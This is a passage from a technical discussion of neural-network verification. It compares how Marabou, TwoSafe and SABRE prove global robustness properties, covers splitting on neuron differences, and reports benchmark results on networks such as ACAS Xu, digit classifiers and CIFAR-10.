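All four of Marabou's proofs concern the law-school network, which has 7 ReLUs. Its composed network has at most 4⁷ = 16,384 sign cases, and both tools needed only about two seconds per query. The next network, for particle jets, has 80 ReLUs, so the same bound is 4⁸⁰, a 49-digit number. The limit of 15 ReLUs mentioned earlier comes from the 2026 paper, whereas the 2024 paper describes its networks as having up to 50 neurons.

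The softmax approximation explains part of this gap. The 2026 paper attributes the spurious counterexamples to it and gives an error of up to 0.40 for five classes, somewhat more than the formula above gives. TwoSafe uses the margin condition described earlier, whose error shrinks as the threshold c rises. With five classes, this error falls from 0.21 at c = 0.9 to 0.03 at c = 0.99. The older method has to allow for its maximum error at every threshold.

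However, TwoSafe proved 23 queries that Marabou did not, and Marabou gave a spurious counterexample for only 5 of them. On the other 18, it ran out of time or memory. The approximation may have contributed to those failures too, since a 35-segment function for every output adds many cases. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of composition from the effect of this encoding. Marabou's 10 proofs on the digit networks, where numerical equivalence required no softmax, are better evidence that the solver itself performs poorly on large composed networks.

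TwoSafe's results also show that network size is a poor guide to difficulty. On the widest network, an activity classifier with 500 ReLUs, every input can vary over its whole normalised range. TwoSafe still proved 13 of the 20 queries, each without splitting and in under 13 seconds. This network was trained with L1 regularisation, which penalises large weights and has helped in other verification problems. The ACAS Xu network has only 300 ReLUs, but they are spread over six layers. For the definition that requires confidence in both inputs, at ε = 0.001, TwoSafe needed 2,838 splits and 146 seconds at a confidence of 0.99, and 168,798 splits and almost two hours at 0.6.

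The ACAS Xu proofs cover only part of the input space, because they confine three of the five inputs to narrow ranges. The property could also hold trivially, since no pair can violate it if no input in that region reaches the required confidence. TwoSafe checks for this by evaluating the centres of its zonotopes, and found sufficiently confident inputs for every network except this one.

### Splitting on differences

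Fukuda and colleagues combined search with difference tracking in SABRE, a branch-and-bound tool that fixes the sign of the difference between the inputs to twin neurons, instead of the sign of each neuron's own input.

In the example, the inputs to h₂ and its twin differ by d = Δ₁ − Δ₂. If d ≥ 0, the difference h₂ − h₂′ is at most d, so

g ≤ (Δ₁ + Δ₂) + (Δ₁ − Δ₂) = 2Δ₁ ≤ 2ε

If d ≤ 0, the difference is at most 0 and g ≤ Δ₁ + Δ₂ ≤ 2ε. One split therefore lowers the linear difference bound from 3ε to the true maximum.

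In a small example from Fukuda and colleagues, splitting an individual neuron leaves the output difference in [−0.15, 0.15], and splitting a difference leaves it in [−0.067, 0.15]. The second range most likely describes only one of the two cases. Swapping the inputs turns each case into the other and reverses the sign of the output difference, so the other case should have the range [−0.15, 0.067]. Together the two ranges still cover [−0.15, 0.15], so the example is evidence that splitting a difference tightens the subproblems, but this one split does not yet improve the bound on the whole problem.

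This kind of splitting is not complete, because fixing the sign of d only places h₂ − h₂′ between 0 and d. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for x in [−1, 1]. If x exceeds x′ by t, each ReLU term contributes between 0 and t to the output difference, so the upper bound is 2t, although the true difference is t. Further splits on differences can't tighten this bound, because the signs of both ReLUs' input differences are already known. Fixing the signs of x and x′ themselves gives the exact answer.

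#### Results on 817 problems

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems. They started each one with RaVeN, a tool that tracks differences but does not split, and applied branch and bound where RaVeN failed. They compared SABRE with two variants that split individual neurons and differ in how they choose the next neuron:

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by splitting neurons (two variants) | Added by SABRE |
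|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 12 / 9 | 67 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 23 / 27 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 6 / 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 158 | 10 | 28 / 31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 24 / 23 | 33 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 93 / 98 | 204 |

SABRE added about twice as many solutions as either variant but left 498 problems (61%) unsolved. The image problems are also far from global in the usual sense, because both inputs must lie within 2 to 12 grey levels of a chosen image and within 1 to 3 levels of each other.

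The order of the splits matters almost as much as their type. SABRE picks the split that it estimates would tighten the output bound the most. When Fukuda and colleagues replaced this rule with random choices, the number of added solutions fell from 204 to 116. Both variants that split individual neurons added fewer than 116, even with a careful choice of splits.

SABRE solves each problem with few cases, because each case requires a linear program over both copies. On average it examined about 116 subproblems per solved ACAS Xu problem and 26 per solved problem on the convolutional digit network. TwoSafe could make 168,798 splits because its propagation takes much less computation. A tool that can examine only a few dozen cases needs bounds that are nearly good enough before the search begins.

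#### When individual neurons are the better choice

CIFAR-10 is the exception in the table, and the result there depends on ε:

| ε | Added by splitting neurons (two variants) | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 16 / 16 | 5 |
| 2/256 | 8 / 11 | 10 |
| 3/256 | 4 / 4 | 8 |

Fukuda and colleagues explain that splitting a difference achieves less when the difference is already small. In the example network, likewise, the split on d removes an error of ε, which shrinks to zero as the inputs approach each other, while the relaxation gap of h₂ stays at 0.5. They also found that the CIFAR-10 network has many more unstable neurons than the other image networks, so each split resolves a smaller share of the total error.

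In another experiment, they varied how many of the inputs could change, using 45 problems each time. The number of unstable ReLUs in the two copies, out of 2,068, rose with the number of inputs that could change:

| Inputs that can change | Average unstable ReLUs | Solved by splitting neurons (better variant) | Solved by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 17 | 40 | 41 |
| 25% | 36 | 28 | 40 |
| 50% | 83 | 20 | 35 |
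| 100% | 406 | 17 | 24 |

With 17 unstable ReLUs, both kinds of search solve nearly all the problems. Their results diverge at 36, and at 406 even SABRE solves only about half. Search can make up for loose bounds when few neurons are unstable. Splitting on differences lets it do so with more unstable neurons, but there is still a limit.

These experiments do not include α,β-CROWN, so they do not show how SABRE compares with the strongest general verifier on a composed network. Fukuda and colleagues propose a search that chooses between differences and individual neurons at each step. It could handle functions like ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), but it would need a rule for when to switch, which they leave to future work.
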